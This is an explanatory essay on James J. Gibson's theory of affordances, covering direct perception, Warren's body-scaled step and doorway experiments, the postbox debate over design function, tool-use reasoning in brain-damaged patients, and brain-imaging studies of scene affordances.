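# Gibson's theory of affordances and its influence on AI research into what things are for

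## What did Gibson mean by an affordance?

An affordance is what a thing or place lets a particular animal do, for good or ill. A floor affords standing to a person. The surface of a pond affords standing to a water bug but not to a person, and the edge of a cliff affords a fall. The American psychologist James J. Gibson (1904–1979) coined the noun from the verb "to afford" and first used it in print in 1966. He gave the idea its fullest treatment in *The Theory of Affordances*, the eighth chapter of his 1979 book. He also made the more contentious claim that people and animals see what things afford without inferring it from anything simpler.

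Interface designers and robot builders later adopted the word "affordance", and some also adopted parts of the theory. To identify those parts, we need to understand the theory as Gibson left it, starting with the account of seeing he wanted to replace.

### Seeing as inference

Most psychologists of the mid-twentieth century held some version of a view of perception that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist. Hochberg explains this view in *James Jerome Gibson*, a memoir of his former colleague. Light falls on a mosaic of receptors in the eye, and no single receptor can register how far away an object is. Nor does the size of the retinal image show the distance, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. So the viewer learns from experience that certain patterns, the "depth cues", go along with distance,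 and combines these cues with the size of the image to work out the object's size. Helmholtz called this last step "unconscious inference".

Motion raised the same difficulty. *Direct Perception* (Michaels and Carello, 1981), an introduction to Gibson's approach, gives the example of a photograph of a moving car, which doesn't show whether the car is going forwards or backwards. If the eye delivers a series of such snapshots, memory has to join them up before anyone can see a car reversing. On this view, meaning comes last, because a patch of brown light has nothing to do with sitting. A person looking at a chair must assemble a shape from sensations, match it to memories of chairs, and recall that chairs are for sitting on.

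Textbooks still teach roughly this view. Warren, a psychologist who did much of the experimental work described below, gives the modern wording in the 2021 essay *Information is where you find it*: vision is an "ill-posed" problem, because infinitely many scenes could have produced any one image, and the viewer needs prior knowledge to pick out the most likely one. Gibson thought this reasoning was circular. If seeing requires knowledge of the world, the perceiver must have acquired that knowledge before being able to see.

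### The optic array and the landing aircraft

Gibson's account of vision starts from the optic array, the structured light that reaches a point of observation from all directions, rather than from the retinal image. When the observer moves, nearly everything in the array changes, but some patterns, which he called invariants, stay the same. An invariant "specifies" a fact about the world if, in the animal's normal surroundings, the pattern occurs only when the fact holds. For example, the way ground texture grows denser towards the horizon specifies the slant of the ground.

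His best-known case came out of the Second World War, when he ran a film research unit for the US Army Air Force. As Warren recounts, Gibson and his colleagues mounted a camera in the nose of an aeroplane, filmed glide landings, projected the film on a screen and traced how each point moved. The points streamed outwards from a single centre, and that centre, the focus of expansion, lay exactly where the aircraft was heading. The speed at which a point drifts across the pilot's view is

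$$\dot{\beta} = \frac{V \sin \beta}{d}$$

where $V$ is the speed of the aircraft, $d$ is the distance to the point, and $\beta$ is the angle between the point and the line of travel. For an aircraft gliding at 50 metres per second, a patch of ground 500 metres away and 10 degrees off the line of travel drifts by about one degree per second. At 20 degrees off, the drift is about two degrees per second. Dead ahead, where $\beta$ is zero, nothing drifts at all.

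That still point shows the pilot where the glide will end, at any speed and over any textured terrain. A pilot who keeps it on the runway need not work out height or distance. (Gibson may not have been the first to notice. G. C. Grindley described the same radial pattern in a classified British report of March 1942, and Warren thinks it possible that several groups found it independently.)

People seem to steer by this pattern when there is enough of it. Warren and his colleagues had people walk to a target in virtual reality while the display shifted the focus of expansion 10 degrees away from their true direction. With a lone target in the dark, the walkers headed for where the target appeared to be, which took them along a curve. Their paths straightened as the experimenters added textured surfaces, as expected if the walkers were using the flow. Other laboratories have since found evidence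 both for and against this explanation.

Gibson called perception of this kind direct because the perceiver detects information already in the light, sound or touch, rather than inferring the fact from simpler percepts. According to Mace's review, Gibson also claimed that no memory or other cognitive structure contributes to perception, and that perceiving is more like resonance. The claim covers only successful perception. Warren restates it as the hypothesis that if animals can perceive a property, some pattern in the stimulation, however complex, must specify it. Animals may have to learn to detect the pattern, and there may be many properties they never perceive.

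The hypothesis also depends on normal surroundings. The angle between an object's base and the horizon indicates the object's size because gravity keeps most things on the ground. A critic can object that relying on such regularities amounts to using prior knowledge. Warren addresses this objection at length, and computational vision researchers would raise stronger ones.

### What makes a seat

A psychologist could accept that light specifies geometric facts such as heading and slant but deny that it specifies anything about use. In the 1979 chapter, Gibson tried to close that gap by describing uses in terms of the properties of surfaces. If a surface is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight, it affords support. If it is also about knee-high, it affords sitting. Each condition is needed, because a person slides off a slope,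 cannot settle on a sharp ridge, topples from a narrow rail, falls through wet cardboard, and has to climb to reach a shelf at chest height. Colour and texture make no difference, and neither does origin, since a rock ledge can meet the conditions as well as a couch can.

Several of these conditions depend on the person's size and weight. A crate that holds a child may collapse under an adult, and a bench that is knee-high to an adult is closer to table height for a child. Gibson treated grasping the same way. An object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

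Gibson argued that the layout and substance of the surfaces make up the affordance, and that light specifies both. Light therefore specifies the affordance, and whoever sees the surfaces in relation to their own body sees a place to sit. Gibson called this "a radical hypothesis", and the doubtful part is the move from many invariants to one. Light could specify both flatness and height without the visual system responding to the combination as a unit. He replied that a compound of invariants is "just another invariant", and guessed that an animal would find the unit easier to perceive than all its parts separately. He conceded that experimenters could not think of a way to measure such compounds, but said they needed only an exact mathematical description, which he did not supply for the seat.

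Gibson also proposed that when people look at objects, they ordinarily notice affordances rather than colour, shape and size, though they can report those qualities if an experimenter asks. He thought infants notice what a thing affords before they notice its colour or form as such.

Much of the confusion about the word comes from a passage in which Gibson wrote that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like". The example of a seat helps explain this. Whether a bench is knee-high to a woman depends on the height of the bench and the length of her legs, not on whether she has noticed the bench or what she thinks of it. The same bench is not knee-high to a toddler, so being knee-high is not a property of the bench alone. Gibson was sometimes less careful about this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes that he sometimes wrote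 of affordances as properties of objects and sometimes as relations between objects and perceivers, and the formal definitions that psychologists and roboticists later proposed divide along much the same line. He always held, however, that affordances are in the environment and not in the mind.

Perceptual mistakes support Gibson's view that an affordance can exist without anyone perceiving it. His wife, the developmental psychologist Eleanor Gibson, and Richard Walk laid sturdy glass over a drop and put crawling infants beside it. Many of the infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it. The glass afforded support, but they did not see that it did. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake and perceives an affordance that is absent, a way through.

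The examples also raise a problem for Gibson. If the light above a glass-covered drop matches the light above an open one, that pattern of light specifies a drop only where sheets of glass are rare.

### Koffka's fruit and Lewin's arrows

Gibson openly traced the idea to the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive organised wholes rather than building them out of separate sensations. From 1928 to 1941 he taught at Smith College alongside Kurt Koffka, one of the school's founders. Koffka had noticed that people seem to perceive a thing's meaning as immediately as its colour. In his 1935 textbook he wrote that a fruit says "Eat me" and water says "Drink me", and he called this quality "demand character". Kurt Lewin, another Gestalt psychologist, had coined *Aufforderungscharakter* for much the same thing. One translator rendered it as "invitation character" in 1929 and another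 as "valence" in 1931, which became the usual term. Lewin drew valences with arrows that pushed a person towards an object or away from it.

Neither man could find a place for such qualities in physics, so both placed them in the object as experienced, not in the physical object. They held that the qualities came from the observer's need. For Koffka, a postbox has its demand character only for someone with a letter to post.

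Gibson kept the immediacy but rejected the rest, insisting that a thing's affordance does not change as the observer's need changes. A need may affect whether someone attends to the affordance, but "the affordance, being invariant, is always there". In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an apple still affords eating to a person who is not hungry. It does not afford eating to a cat, even a hungry one, because the affordance depends on the cat's body, which does not change with hunger.

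Gibson had other sources as well. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, trace his refusal to divide the world into physical and mental halves to the philosopher William James, whose ideas Gibson learned at Princeton from his teacher Edwin Holt. Edward Tolman, another student of Holt's, wrote in 1932 of "manipulanda", the properties of objects that support an animal's movements. He listed "sit-in-able-nesses" among them, a term very close to the "sit-on-able" Gibson used nearly half a century later. Lobo and colleagues count "manipulanda" as an inspiration for affordances, but note key differences between the two theories.

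Gibson's break with Koffka and Lewin made affordances easier to study than valences. A valence changes with a person's needs, so it is hard to measure without also measuring the need each time. An affordance stays the same as hunger and mood vary, so an experimenter can study it by measuring physical dimensions such as length.

### Steps, legs and doorways

The first published experiment specifically on affordances appeared five years after Gibson's death. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), William Warren studied how people see whether they can climb a step. Gibson had written that affordances need measuring relative to the animal, so Warren divided the height of the step (the "riser") by the length of the climber's leg. This gives a body-scaled ratio, which has no units. He predicted that the ratio at which a step becomes too high to climb would be the same for everyone, however tall.

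Warren sorted adult men into a short group and a tall group, showed them steps of different heights, and asked whether they could climb each one. A man's critical height was the height he judged climbable half the times he saw it. Tall men had higher critical heights than short men, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided the critical heights by leg length. The ratio was 0.88 for both groups.

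The figure follows from how a leg folds. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* gives Warren's model of the highest step a climber can reach:

$$R_c = L + U - W$$

Here $L$ is the length of the whole leg, $U$ the length of the upper leg and $W$ the length of the lower leg. The hip is at height $L$. A climber who raises the thigh until it touches the trunk lifts the knee to $L + U$, and the lower leg hangs down from the knee, so the foot is at $L + U - W$. In *On possibilities for action*, a review of affordance experiments, Barsingerhorn, Zaal and colleagues (2012) report that the upper leg averaged 0.44 of total leg length in Warren's measurements. The lower leg makes up the other 0.56, so the foot reaches $1 + 0.44 - 0.56 = 0.88$ of leg length.

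Warren measured leg length as standing height minus sitting height, according to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*. If one person's legs are 75 centimetres long by this measure and another's are 95, the highest steps they can climb are 0.88 × 75 = 66 centimetres and 0.88 × 95 = 83.6 centimetres respectively. A 75-centimetre ledge is therefore a climbable step for the second person but a barrier for the first.

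Warren found a second constant by measuring how much energy people used in climbing. The riser that took the least energy to climb was 0.26 of leg length, and people judging by eye preferred risers of the same proportion. For the same two people, the easiest steps would be about 19.5 and 24.7 centimetres high. This optimal ratio is arguably more interesting than the critical ratio, because it describes how well an action suits a body, while the critical ratio marks only the point at which the action becomes impossible.

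Leg length was a good first approximation. Barsingerhorn and colleagues describe later work by Jürgen Konczak's group, which predicted the real limit more accurately than Warren's ratio by also including hip flexibility and leg strength. Leonard Mark changed the body itself by having people stand on 10-centimetre blocks while they judged seats and steps. They misjudged their limits at first and then adjusted, even though they kept overestimating the height of the blocks, so they were not adjusting by working out that height and adding it on. In a later study, people adjusted little or not at all unless they could move, even if only by leaning and turning their heads.

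This shows that people judge their surroundings relative to their own bodies, but not whether they perceive the fit directly. Someone could see the height of the step, remember the length of their legs and compare the two, which is the kind of inference Gibson denied. Warren and Suzanne Whang investigated this problem in 1987 using doorways.

Warren and Whang first asked large and small adults to walk naturally through gaps of different widths. People began to turn their shoulders when the gap was narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width, whatever their size. (Sridhar Ravi and colleagues found that bumblebees of different sizes similarly began to turn sideways at gaps of about twice their wingspan.) Warren and Whang then had people stand still, look through a small opening with one eye, and judge whether they could walk straight through. The boundary fell at 1.16 shoulder widths for both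 groups, and it stayed there when people judged with both eyes while walking. The difference between 1.3 and 1.16 may come from a slight difference in the instructions. The figure also depends heavily on what an experimenter counts as the limit, since a person can fit through a doorway that is much too narrow to walk through without turning. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that definitions of the critical point vary so much between studies that the results are hard to compare.

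The third experiment asked what in the light could carry a measure of the viewer's body. Warren and Whang's candidate was eye height. Suppose the viewer's eyes are at height $E$ and a gap of width $G$ stands on the ground at distance $D$. The base of the gap lies at an angle $\alpha$ below the horizon, with $\tan\alpha = E/D$. Half the gap takes up an angle $\beta$, with $\tan\beta = G/2D$. Dividing one by the other removes the distance:

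$$\frac{G}{E} = \frac{2\tan\beta}{\tan\alpha}$$

So two angles in the optic array give the gap's width in units of the viewer's own eye height, and the viewer doesn't need to know how far away the gap is. Shoulders are about a quarter as wide as the eyes are high, so a boundary at 1.16 shoulder widths is 0.29 eye heights, or about 46 centimetres for someone with eyes at 160 centimetres.

To test this, the experimenters secretly raised the floor on the far side of the viewing hole. This brings the base of the gap nearer to the horizon, which makes $\alpha$ smaller and the gap wider relative to eye height. If the floor rose by 20 centimetres, for example, our viewer's eyes would be 140 centimetres above it, and the boundary should drop to about 41 centimetres. People did accept narrower gaps, and the boundary was 0.29 of the new effective eye height, compared with 0.28 when the floor was flat.

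This is strong evidence about which pattern in the light people depend on, but weaker evidence that perception is direct. A follower of Helmholtz can accept every measurement and say that the visual system treats eye height as known and computes the size of the gap from it. Gibson had only asserted that some optical patterns relate the environment to the perceiver's body, and the result gave his side a worked example of one.

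### What the ratios leave out

Later experiments covered sitting, reaching, ducking under barriers and walking up slopes, and most of them used Warren's method. The experimenter divides a measure of the environment by a measure of the body, and a participant judges whether an action is possible. In *To afford or not to afford*, Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) reviewed this literature as roboticists looking for ideas they could build with. They found it large but narrow, since the method does not involve learning, recognition or reasoning.

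Learning plainly matters in perceiving affordances. In a study that Barsingerhorn and colleagues summarise, Karen Adolph followed infants as they met slopes of varying steepness. Over weeks of crawling, the infants became almost perfect at judging which slopes were risky. When they began to walk, their judgement became poor and had to improve all over again. What they had learned was tied to a way of moving, since a general ability to see steepness would have carried over to walking. Gibson accepted that children learn affordances, but he did no research on how. Eleanor Gibson did, and she described it as a narrowing down, in which a child discovers the information that specifies an affordance among everything that reaches the senses.

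Gibson's theory also leaves out how people recognize particular objects. Şahin and colleagues point out that someone who wants to sit down can look for anything that can be sat on, but this doesn't help them find their own chair.

Tools are the most important omission for the question of what things are for. Gibson wrote about them at some length, observing that a long object of moderate size and weight affords wielding and can serve as a club, or as a rake for a chimpanzee pulling in a banana from beyond the bars. But it is hard to see which measurements would form a ratio for tools. Whether a stick will do as a hammer depends on its mass and stiffness, the grip and the nail, and no ratio of one length to another captures that. The stair and doorway studies give little guidance on how a person or machine might perceive whether the stick will do.

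The phrase "what a thing is for" can refer to an object's design function or to its possible uses. Its design function is what its maker made it for, or what people conventionally keep it for, even if it can't do that job now. A possible use is anything an agent could do with the object, whether or not its maker intended it. Sitting is both the design function of a sound kitchen chair and one of its possible uses. If the chair loses two legs, sitting is still its design function but no longer a possible use. A rock ledge at knee height can be sat on even though nobody made it for anything. A chair also has many possible uses that its maker didn't have in mind, such as standing on it to change a bulb, wedging a door with it, or crawling under it.

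Gibson's affordances are closer to possible uses than to intended purposes, though they also include things that are not uses, such as falling off a cliff. Warren's participants likewise judged what their bodies could do with steps and doorways, regardless of whether anyone had meant the step for climbing. In Gibson's chapter, a stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, and none of these is what it is really for. The postbox is harder to classify, because Gibson wrote that it affords letter-mailing only "in a community with a postal system", and measuring the slot or the hand cannot show whether the community has one.

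## Did Gibson think people can see what a thing is for?

Gibson thought people can see what they could do with a thing. He was less clear about whether they can see its design function, the job its maker or community means it to do. Nearly everything he wrote about tools concerns possible uses, and his position on those is consistent. But he also discussed the postbox, which is useful only because an institution, the postal service, delivers the letters, and that discussion is hard to reconcile with the rest.

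### Clubs, knives and string

The 1979 chapter lists hand-held objects. Gibson describes most of them by shape and substance, then says what action these make possible, and only then gives the familiar name. A long object that affords wielding becomes a club or a hammer when someone strikes with it. A rigid staff also affords leverage. A pointed one affords piercing, and people call it a spear if it is large and a needle or an awl if it is small. A rigid object with a sharp edge affords cutting and scraping, so it is a knife. A rigid object that fits the hand and isn't too heavy affords throwing. Thread, thongs and rope afford knotting, binding and weaving. The last entry covers anything that leaves a trace on a surface, such as a crayon, a brush or a pen. Gibson thought these tools were enormously important because they let people draw and write.

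Gibson mentions design only once in the list, when he says that an edged tool may be designed for striking as well as cutting, and is then an axe. Otherwise, a sharp flint is as much a knife as one made by a cutler. Gibson held the same view of materials. Flint affords chipping and clay affords moulding, and he wrote that to identify such a substance is "to perceive what can be done with it".

The entries contain little about what the tool acts on. This is a significant omission because whether an edge affords cutting depends on the material as well as on the edge and the hand. A table knife, for example, can cut butter but not a branch.

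### The stone that is also a paperweight

In a boxed note in the same chapter, Gibson argued that perceiving an affordance is not the same as classifying an object. A stone is at once a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer and a pendulum bob, and someone can also pile it on another stone to start a wall. If people had to classify the stone before they could see its use, they would have to settle on one kind, and it is not obvious how they would then notice its other uses. Gibson thought that someone who knows what they can do with the stone may call it whatever they please.

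Gibson drew support from Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that no single feature belongs to all games and only to games. Board games, card games and ball games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Gibson took this to show that objects don't fall into fixed classes with defining features. People still learn to use things and see their uses, so they can't be doing it by checking definitions.

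This is a good argument against one version of the mediated approach, in which a person matches an object to a definition, retrieves a name and looks up the use. It is weaker against a version with looser categories, in which a person might compare the object with remembered hammers and judge whether it is similar enough. "Family resemblance" would fairly describe that process. The argument also shows only that people can see some uses without classifying the object. They may still find out other uses by classifying, as they plausibly do with a fire extinguisher.

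Another complaint about the stone example is that an idea which allows so many uses is empty. Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, quotes the psychologist James Cutting, who granted that a sheet of paper doesn't afford flying to Baghdad but objected that infinitely many other affordances remain. Costall replies that people can do many things with an object, but not everything. Someone can throw an apple or shoot arrows at it, but a person with no food starves, whatever other objects are around. That seems right, though it doesn't explain which uses a person will notice. Gibson attributed that to the person's needs and attention.

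The example is older than Gibson's chapter. Susi and Ziemke (2005), in *On the Subject of Objects*, describe how the German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) wrote about a stone that supports a walker on a road until the walker throws it at an angry dog. Von Uexküll held that the walker imprints the new meaning on the stone, and that the walker's mood determines which meaning it gets. He supported this with hermit crabs, which carry sea anemones on their shells for protection. A crab that had lost its anemones put a new one on its shell, a crab that had lost its shell tried and failed to crawl inside the anemone, and a hungry crab ate it. One advantage of putting affordances in the environment, as Gibson did, is that the failed attempt counts as a mistake, because the anemone never afforded shelter. Von Uexküll has more trouble calling it a mistake, because on his account the anemone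 had acquired a "dwelling tone" as soon as the crab treated it as a home.

### How could light specify a postal system?

Koffka said a postbox invites mailing only when someone has a letter to post. Gibson replied that the real postbox affords mailing to anyone who writes letters "in a community with a postal system", even someone with nothing to post today. He added that people perceive this fact when they identify the postbox as a postbox, and apprehend it "whether the postbox is in sight or out of sight". He wrote that everyone over six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is.

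These remarks are sensible but hard to fit into his theory. Identifying a postbox as a postbox looks very much like classifying it. A postbox around the corner sends no light to the eye, so anyone who apprehends its affordance must rely on something like memory, which Gibson said played no part in perception. Knowing what a postbox is *for* means knowing its design function, whereas the note about the stone concerns only possible uses.

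When the mailbox is in plain view, light can specify a rigid container with a slot at a convenient height, and so perhaps that an envelope will go in and won't easily come out. But mailing a letter also requires someone to empty the box, other people to sort the letters, and a carrier to take this one to the right door, and people can't see any of that by looking at the box.

The vision scientist Stephen Palmer pressed the objection by comparing a mailbox with a trash can. A letter drops into either equally well, so both afford the same physical action. Only the mailbox affords mailing, because of what other people do with the contents. A person seems to have to recognise which one is the mailbox before knowing that it will get a letter delivered, so they identify the category before the use, as in the mediated approach.

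The difference in appearance between the two does not solve the problem. People do find postboxes by colour, which is red in Britain and blue in the United States. But Gibson could dismiss colour as irrelevant to whether something is a seat because it has no effect on whether a surface holds a person up. Colour has no effect on whether a box can hold letters either, so people who find a postbox by its colour are relying on the kind of feature that Gibson's account of the seat left out.

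### Three ways to answer Palmer

One reply is that people learn to see such things. Gibson described perceptual learning as an education of attention, in which people come to notice patterns they had missed, without adding remembered knowledge to their sensations. Susi and Ziemke retell an example from von Uexküll that fits this description quite well. A man who had never come across a ladder saw only rods and holes until someone showed him how to climb it, though the rungs had been climbable and their spacing visible all along.

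The postbox is different, because only the postal service's convention connects red paint with delivery. In 1981 Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended Gibson against the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, and noted that even these critics accepted that people could perceive affordances directly if light lawfully specified them. The link between the slant of a field and the pattern of its texture follows from geometry and holds wherever the ground is textured, whereas the link between red boxes and the mail holds only in countries where the post office chose that colour.

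A follower of Gibson could reply that this is good enough, since Gibson only required a pattern to be reliable in the animal's normal surroundings. That reply works, but it would also mean that a skull and crossbones on a bottle specifies poison and a road sign specifies the town ahead. It would then be hard to say how direct perception differs from learning that one thing goes with another.

Someone could also answer Palmer by counting the postal system as part of the environment. Gibson thought it a mistake to separate the cultural environment from the natural one, and a sorting office is as real as a cliff. The philosopher Martin Heidegger had said something similar about equipment. In Susi and Ziemke's summary, he held that useful things always belong with other useful things. A hammer goes with hammering, hammering with fastening, and fastening with protection from the weather. On this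 view, the postbox does afford mailing, and it would stop doing so if the postal service closed.

This account explains convincingly what the affordance *is*, but it explains less well how people perceive it. It helps that people look at their surroundings for years. Someone who watched a postbox all day would see neighbours put letters in and a driver take them away. But they still wouldn't see a letter arrive at its destination, and people don't need to watch a postbox like this before they use one. Heidegger didn't think looking was the way to find out about equipment. He wrote that people discover a hammer's handiness by hammering, not by staring at it, however keenly.

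Costall, a psychologist who finds much to admire in Gibson, concedes more to the critics. He agrees that a stranger to mailboxes could not work out what they afford by looking at them in isolation from other people. He thinks Gibson should have separated affordances in general from what Costall calls canonical affordances, "the conventional, normative meanings of things". A chair is for sitting on, even when nobody is sitting on it or someone is using it as a ladder. People new to an object of this kind usually try to find out its intended function rather than look for a meaning of their own in it.

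Costall adds that even this depends on more than the single object. He describes a group of Copenhagen archaeology students who excavated the campsite of the Roskilde rock festival and found plenty of beer cans and used condoms, a few food wrappers and one hash pipe. All these things have definite canonical affordances, but the music, which was the reason they were there, left no trace in the soil. The students suggested that archaeologists a thousand years from now might conclude only that the people there drank much more than they ate.

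A canonical affordance is close to a design function, and Costall's distinction explains the postbox better than anything in Gibson's chapter. But it doesn't support the claim that people directly see what a postbox is for. If people have to learn an artefact's purpose from one another, the light from the artefact is not enough to reveal it. Costall doesn't consider this much of a loss, because he thinks Gibson's important claim was that affordances are real, and that Gibson was wrong to make the information in light the central question. For anyone who wants to build a machine that sees what things are for, however, the information in light matters most.

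### When a thing doesn't look like what it is

A postbox looks the same after the post office stops emptying it. Gibson accepted that appearances can mislead in this way. Koffka had written that each thing says what it is, and Gibson answered that "it may lie", or, more exactly, that a thing "may not look like what it is". People mistake poison ivy for ivy, acid for water and quicksand for sand. A radio cabinet gives no sign of the electric shock inside it.

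Gibson thought that people misperceive when they pick up misinformation, and he applied this to the two cases involving glass. On the visual cliff, where glass covers a drop, infants who patted the glass could feel that it was firm, but the light still had the pattern of a drop. When an adult walks towards a closed glass door, the edges of the doorway spread outwards in the adult's view just as they would if the door were open, so the adult steers as if through an open doorway and walks into the glass. In both cases, Gibson thought, the person mistakes glass for air, which would be dangerous to step onto but safe to walk through. A little dirt or a few highlights on the door would have prevented the accident.

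On this account, the adult made no faulty inference, because the light lacked the information that would have shown a barrier. That is plausible for clean glass. But Gibson also wrote that in these cases the optic array "specified air", although the adult was facing glass. He needed to say instead that the pattern usually occurs with air, which makes the perceiver's success depend on a regularity that can fail.

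Gibson ended the discussion more cautiously than he began it, writing that the "basic affordances" of the environment are *usually* perceivable directly, without an excessive amount of learning. Support and falling are presumably basic. He didn't say whether a hammer's use is basic, and the evidence on tools suggests that the answer depends on which part of the use one means.

### Seeing the handle, working out the nail

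Osiurak, Jarry and Le Gall (2010), in *Grasping the affordances, understanding the reasoning*, argue that people perceive how a tool fits the body but reason about how it will act on something else. Body-scaled ratios can describe how a twig fits a chimpanzee's hand but not how it fits a termite nest, and many twigs that a chimpanzee can hold are too thick for the hole. People can also judge that a tree trunk is long enough to bridge a river even when they can move neither.

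Gibson's followers Jeffrey Wagman and Claudia Carello asked people to wield wooden rods and rate how good each would be for hammering or poking. People could tell by feel because a rod's resistance to being swung depends on how its mass is distributed. Osiurak and colleagues point out that the experimenters had first demonstrated both jobs, pounding a peg that was stuck firmly in a block and pushing out a loose one. The participants therefore already understood the jobs, so the study shows how people select a tool but not how they work out that a rod could drive a peg.

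For that step, Osiurak and colleagues propose "technical reasoning", which relies on abstract principles that people learn from experience. Their example is tracing, in which a crumbly object leaves a mark on a porous one if one is darker than the other. Someone who understands this can use a pencil on paper, chalk on tarmac or an eye pencil on an eyelid. Gibson's list includes things that leave traces, but it does not describe what the surface must be like.

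The main evidence comes from people with damage to the left side of the brain. Some of them lose the ability to use familiar objects although they can still move and understand speech. Such a patient may light a candle correctly and then try to smoke it. *Shaping the physical world to our ends* (2025) recounts that neuropsychologists first attributed these disorders to damaged programs for handling common tools. If that were the whole explanation, the patients should do as well as anyone else with tools they had never seen. Georg Goldenberg and Sonja Hagmann tested this by asking patients to choose and apply novel tools to solve mechanical problems. The patients who did badly tended to have trouble with familiar tools too.

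Osiurak's group then tested 20 patients with left-brain damage, 11 with right-brain damage and 41 healthy people. In one task, participants used objects conventionally, such as turning a screw with a screwdriver. In another, they had to manage without the usual tool, such as by turning the screw with a knife. The patients with left-brain damage did worse at the unusual uses than either other group, and the worse they did, the more trouble they had with the conventional uses.

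A smaller study by the same group assessed grip and use separately. The researchers asked 16 patients with left-brain damage to pick up a familiar object, such as a hammer, and show how to use it on its usual partner, such as a nail. Fifteen of them gripped the object suitably, but four of those fifteen then had difficulty using it.

These results support a division between the two abilities, though four patients is a small number. They are weaker evidence that people reason about the nail. A single injury often damages neighbouring parts of the brain, which could make two abilities fail together even if they work separately. And a Gibsonian can say that people perceive the fit between two objects much as they perceive the fit between an object and the hand. Michael Turvey proposed something like this in 1992, when he allowed that whether a twig suits a nest depends on the tree branches it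 has to fit as well as on the bird. Osiurak and colleagues object that this describes the physics without explaining how anyone finds out about it. That is a fair criticism, but a "technical law" of tracing doesn't explain much about that either.

The patients also provide some support for Gibson's note about the stone. Brain damage can impair the ability to use an object without impairing knowledge of what it is for, or the reverse. Some patients cannot name an object in front of them but can show with a gesture how to use it, so at least some of what people know about using things doesn't depend on naming them.

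Seeing a picture of a tool may prepare healthy people only to reach and grasp, not to use the tool. Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis found that people press a button faster with the right hand when a pictured tool has its handle on the right, even if the handle has nothing to do with the task. But Guy Vingerhoets and colleagues got a similar effect with simple graspable shapes that had no apparent use.

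Roche and Chainay (2017), in *Is there a Competition between Functional and Situational Affordances during Action Initiation*, looked at design function more directly. They gave 20 students a knife, a screwdriver and two plain bars, and two boxes in which these tools had unfamiliar uses. Before each trial the students saw one of the objects for half a second. They were slower to start if they had seen the knife or the screwdriver, regardless of which object they then had to use. In a second experiment the students also had to act on the first object, and the delay appeared only when both objects were everyday tools. A tool's ordinary use can evidently get in the way when people want the tool for something else. Gibson wrote that all the affordances of a stone are consistent with one another, which may still be true as a fact about the stone.

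In the "trap tube" task, a child or monkey uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a hole in the middle. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli tested four capuchin monkeys, and after about 90 trials only one had learned to push the food away from the hole. When the researchers turned the tube over so that the hole was harmless, that monkey went on avoiding it. Children over three succeed within a few trials. Osiurak and colleagues take this as a sign that the children understand something that the monkey had only learned by rote. The difference in learning speed is impressive, but the upside-down tube is weaker evidence, because the monkey loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. And three-year-olds have spent years watching adults handle things, so their success is not a test of Gibson's guess that infants notice what an object affords before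 its colour or form.

### Affordances in the brain scanner

Brain-imaging researchers have studied the affordances of places as well as tools. In *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam asked whether activity in the visual cortex reflects the ways a person could move through a scene, or only what the scene contains.

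Bartnik and Groen (2023), in *Humans and CNNs see differently*, describe collecting 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built scenes without prominent objects, people or animals. They had 152 people label them online, with about 22 people judging each property of each photograph. Some listed the objects or materials, and others marked whether a person could walk, cycle, drive, swim, boat or climb there. The researchers then compared every pair of photographs to see whether scenes that people labelled alike for one property were also alike for another. The action labels correlated only weakly with the other properties, at 0.3 on average, while the other properties correlated with one another at 0.61. According to the project's meeting abstract, *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), all the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variation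 in the action labels.

The researchers scanned the brains of 20 people as they looked at 90 of the photographs. They again compared the photographs in pairs, to test whether scenes that allowed similar actions also produced similar patterns of brain activity. Such scenes did produce similar patterns in regions of the visual cortex that respond strongly to scenes, and the 2025 paper reports that objects, materials and the type of scene could not account for the similarity. The 2024 abstract called the patterns task-dependent, because the correlations were higher when people were labelling actions or objects than when they were doing an unrelated task. The 2025 paper, however, concludes that the patterns do not depend on the task.

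University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025) said the research had shown "for the first time" that affordances are a measurable property of the brain. That claim is too strong, because in 2017 Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein had already linked one of these regions to the paths a person could walk through a room. (Gibson would also have objected to the wording, since he placed affordances in the environment.) But the earlier evidence was mixed. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, a 2018 study led by Groen, found that people group scenes largely by what they could do there, but found no distinct trace of this in the scene regions. Bartnik and Groen suggest that the two studies may have differed because they sampled different actions and places.

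Other recent work is consistent with the 2025 paper. In *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*, Kamps, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people films of movement through scenes and found that this brain region was sensitive to both where a person could walk and which way the viewer was turning. The Amsterdam group has also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, and *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) reports that a signal related to affordances appears within 200 milliseconds, at different moments from the signal for objects.

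This fits Gibson's claim that people notice what they can do in a place without first listing its contents. It doesn't show that they do so without inference, because a well-practised inference could also finish within 200 milliseconds. The studies also provide little evidence about design function. A smooth cycle path may be wide enough for a car even though driving there is forbidden. If someone leaves "drive" unmarked for a photograph of the path, the reason may be its width or the rule against driving.

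Studies of handheld objects come closer to the patient evidence. In *Object-directed action representations are componentially built in parietal cortex* (2025), 25 people in a brain scanner sorted pictures into animals and tools, a task that didn't require them to think about using anything. The researchers compared brain activity for 33 objects with measurements of the hand movements people make when they use them. Objects used with similar movements produced similar patterns of activity in the left parietal lobe, where damage often disrupts tool use. But scans alone cannot show that people need this activity to use a tool. *Effects of left ventro-dorsal stream stimulation on novel tool use* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason for stimulating the brain instead.

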